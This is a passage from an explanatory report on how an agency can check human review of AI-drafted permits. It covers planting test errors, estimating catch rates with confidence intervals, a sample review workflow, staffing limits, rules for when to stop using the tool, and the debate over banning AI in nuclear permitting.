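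An agency can do the same with permits. Suppose it plants 50 errors across many drafts over six months, and the review catches 40 of them. The catch rate is 80%, but 50 errors are a small sample. If p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z is 1.96, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a review catches 40 out of 50 errors, the interval for its catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

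The agency can use the rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and found 12 real ones in the same drafts, the drafts contained about 15 and reviewers missed about three. Across the interval, the estimate ranges from one or two missed errors to six.

If the agency plants the errors before the checker runs, it tests the checker and the reviewers together. Suppose the checker flags 30 of the 50 planted errors and the reviewers find another 10. The combined rate is 80%, but the reviewers found only half of the 20 errors the checker missed. An agency that looked only at the combined rate might credit its staff with errors the checker found.

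Planted errors are a misleading test if they are easier to find than real ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate inserted threats, 34% of the images had a visible fault or showed an unlikely scene. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and one gun lay on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such fakes will score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The researchers still think the method serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

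The mix of planted errors can also distort the rate. Suppose 40 of the agency's 50 planted errors are wrong statements and 10 are omissions. The review catches 38 of the wrong statements and two of the omissions, which again makes 80%. If half of the real errors are omissions, the review catches only about 58% of them. Litvak warns that nobody knows how the mix in that benchmark compares with the mix in real papers. An agency can make its test more realistic by planting mistakes like those its staff have already found in AI drafts, such as a limit taken from the wrong row or a safety limit swapped with an operating range.

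Researchers have worked out several other precautions:

- In Alharbi's experiment, the evidence against each planted error stayed in the paper, so a careful reader could have found it.
- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design with only four errors in each altered copy, at three levels of severity. Reviewers also receive a clean copy of every paper, which shows how often they raise false alarms.
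- According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers moved 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by a single category, which made them wrong but believable, and didn't tell the radiologists.

If a wrong number is planted in a permit to test reviewers, it should be carried through every section that uses that number, as a real error could be. Otherwise, reviewers may catch it only because the sections contradict each other.

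The worst outcome would be for the agency to issue a permit containing an error it planted. The safest way to prevent that is to plant errors in copies of already issued permits and mix them into the reviewers' queue. Nobody can issue such a copy by mistake, but an experienced reviewer may recognise the project. If the agency uses live drafts, it should keep the clean text in a separate file, with a list of every change. After the reviewer submits her corrections, the software reveals the planted errors, and a second person transfers only her other corrections to the clean text. The system should block signing until that person has confirmed that no planted text remains. The agency should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where. This is fairer to them and gives them a reason to keep looking through a long run of good drafts.

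### One workflow for a permit

These measures can be combined into a single process. The times below are illustrative, for a permit that would take an official ten hours to write and review without AI.

| Reviewer's task | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Record answers to five key questions, from the source documents | 30 |
| Compare them with the draft and check the most important claims | 30 |
| Check the 13 claims that the checker could not match to a source | 40 |
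| Read three random sections against their sources | 30 |
| Correct errors and write reasons | 40 |
| Read the whole permit through | 30 |

The AI drafts the permit while the reviewer records her answers. The checker works from the original documents and reports missing items and any claims it can't match to those documents. Corrections get a separate 40 minutes so that they don't cut into the checking time. If there are too many errors to correct in that time, the permit goes back for redrafting. The reviewer can also send an unsourced claim back to the applicant, who usually has to prove it.

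The total is 200 minutes. Reviewing one file in 20 from scratch adds an average of 30 minutes per permit, and planting and removing errors might add another ten. That brings the total to four hours, which saves six hours.

The budget is realistic only if the agency has enough staff. Naito (2026) explains in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Three reviewers with 25 hours a week each can handle about 18 permits a week at four hours per permit. If applicants start using AI and send in 30 a week, the reviewers have only two and a half hours for each. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Hiring helps for a while, but if the workload grows by 30% a year, it will outgrow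 a doubled staff in 2.6 years.

When the queue grows beyond what the staff can review, a manager should have to decide openly whether to delay permits, hire people or limit what applicants can submit. Otherwise the reviewers will deal with the backlog themselves by skipping steps.

A named reviewer of record should be responsible for the permit, and another named official for the tool. The second official runs the tests with planted errors, keeps the version records and has the authority to switch the tool off. Williams found that New York's rules on legal AI leave much of this testing to individual judges and legal aid offices, who have neither the time nor the methods for it; a permit reviewer with a backlog is in much the same position.

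The agency should decide when to stop using the tool before it sees any results. It could require the lower end of the confidence interval for the catch rate to stay above 70%. A result of 40 out of 50 would fail, because the interval starts at 67%, while 160 out of 200 would pass. This rule is strict, because a good tool may fail if the sample is small, but it requires evidence that the tool works before the agency continues to use it. The official should also suspend the tool for a given kind of permit if a serious drafting error gets into a signed permit of that kind, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

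The files reviewed afresh can also help test whether the AI tool is worthwhile. Lijo divides the time a tool saves per task by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. The result is the time lost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. If AI saves six hours per permit and lets through five more errors per 100 permits, the break-even point is 6 ÷ 0.05, or 120 hours per error. A wrong leak limit that forces the company to rebuild a seal and repeat its tests could easily take more time than that. The calculation is unnecessary if the AI process lets through fewer errors than unaided review.

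An agency will also be tempted to stop checking after a run of good drafts. In Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, so the agency would need 352 fully checked drafts without an error to justify stopping. At 18 permits a week, that would take about 20 weeks, with the same model working on the same kind of permit throughout.

### Would it be better not to use AI?

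A careful workflow may make a bad tool look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Rules that require a human check then give officials false confidence in adopting the algorithm, and make the vendors who sell it and the policymakers who choose it less accountable. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed for an error they could not have prevented.

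Much of the evidence on AI drafts supports Green. Deciding first has been tested in more experiments than any other measure, and it left people far worse at spotting the AI's errors than people with no AI. Williams similarly criticises courts for responding to missing evidence about AI's error rates by adding training, checklists and duties to review. An agency could adopt every step in the table above and make the same mistake. The steps that answer Green's objection are the planted errors and the files reviewed afresh, because they can show that the review isn't working. They answer it only if someone outside the project sees the results and the agency switches the tool off when the review fails.

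The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting, because even tiny errors can compromise safety and lead to a catastrophe. Testing reviews with planted errors can't fully address that concern. Even if a review caught all of 300 planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%, and an error that causes an accident may be unlike any that the agency thought to plant.

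A ban would leave the work to unaided reviewers, who are slow and make mistakes, as the wrongly granted default judgments in Los Angeles show. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for nuclear reviews, so it is unclear how much safety a ban would preserve. A ban would also rule out using AI only to check documents that people have written, even though engineers would still work out the safety case themselves.

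For many agencies, the more practical objection is that the extra steps use up the time the AI saved. In the permit example, an official who skimmed the draft for 40 minutes would appear to save more than nine hours instead of six. For a permit that takes four hours by hand, the full workflow would save no time, and the agency should either use a lighter version or let people write the permit. Lijo gives the example of OpenAI, which announced that leading models could do a set of professional tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert had reviewed each result and redone the failures, GPT-5, a 2025 model, was between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster. Newer models fail less often, so experts have to redo less of their work, but someone still has to read it.
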